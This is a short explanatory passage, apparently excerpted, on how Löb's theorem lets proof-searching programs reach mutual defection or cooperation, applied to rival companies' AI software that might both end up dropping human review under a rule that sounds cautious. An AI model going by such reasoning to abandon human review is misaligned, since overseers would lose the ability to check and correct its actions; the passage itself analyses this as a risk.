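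The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a program can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the program can prove the statement. For two copies of the friendlier program, a proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it if they have enough time to search. By the same reasoning, two copies of the suspicious program find a proof that both will cooperate.

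This applies to programs that reason by formal proof, which human boards don't do. But a company might well tell its software to keep human review unless it can prove that a rival will drop it. If the rival's software followed the same rule, both could end up dropping review, even though the rule sounds cautious and generous.
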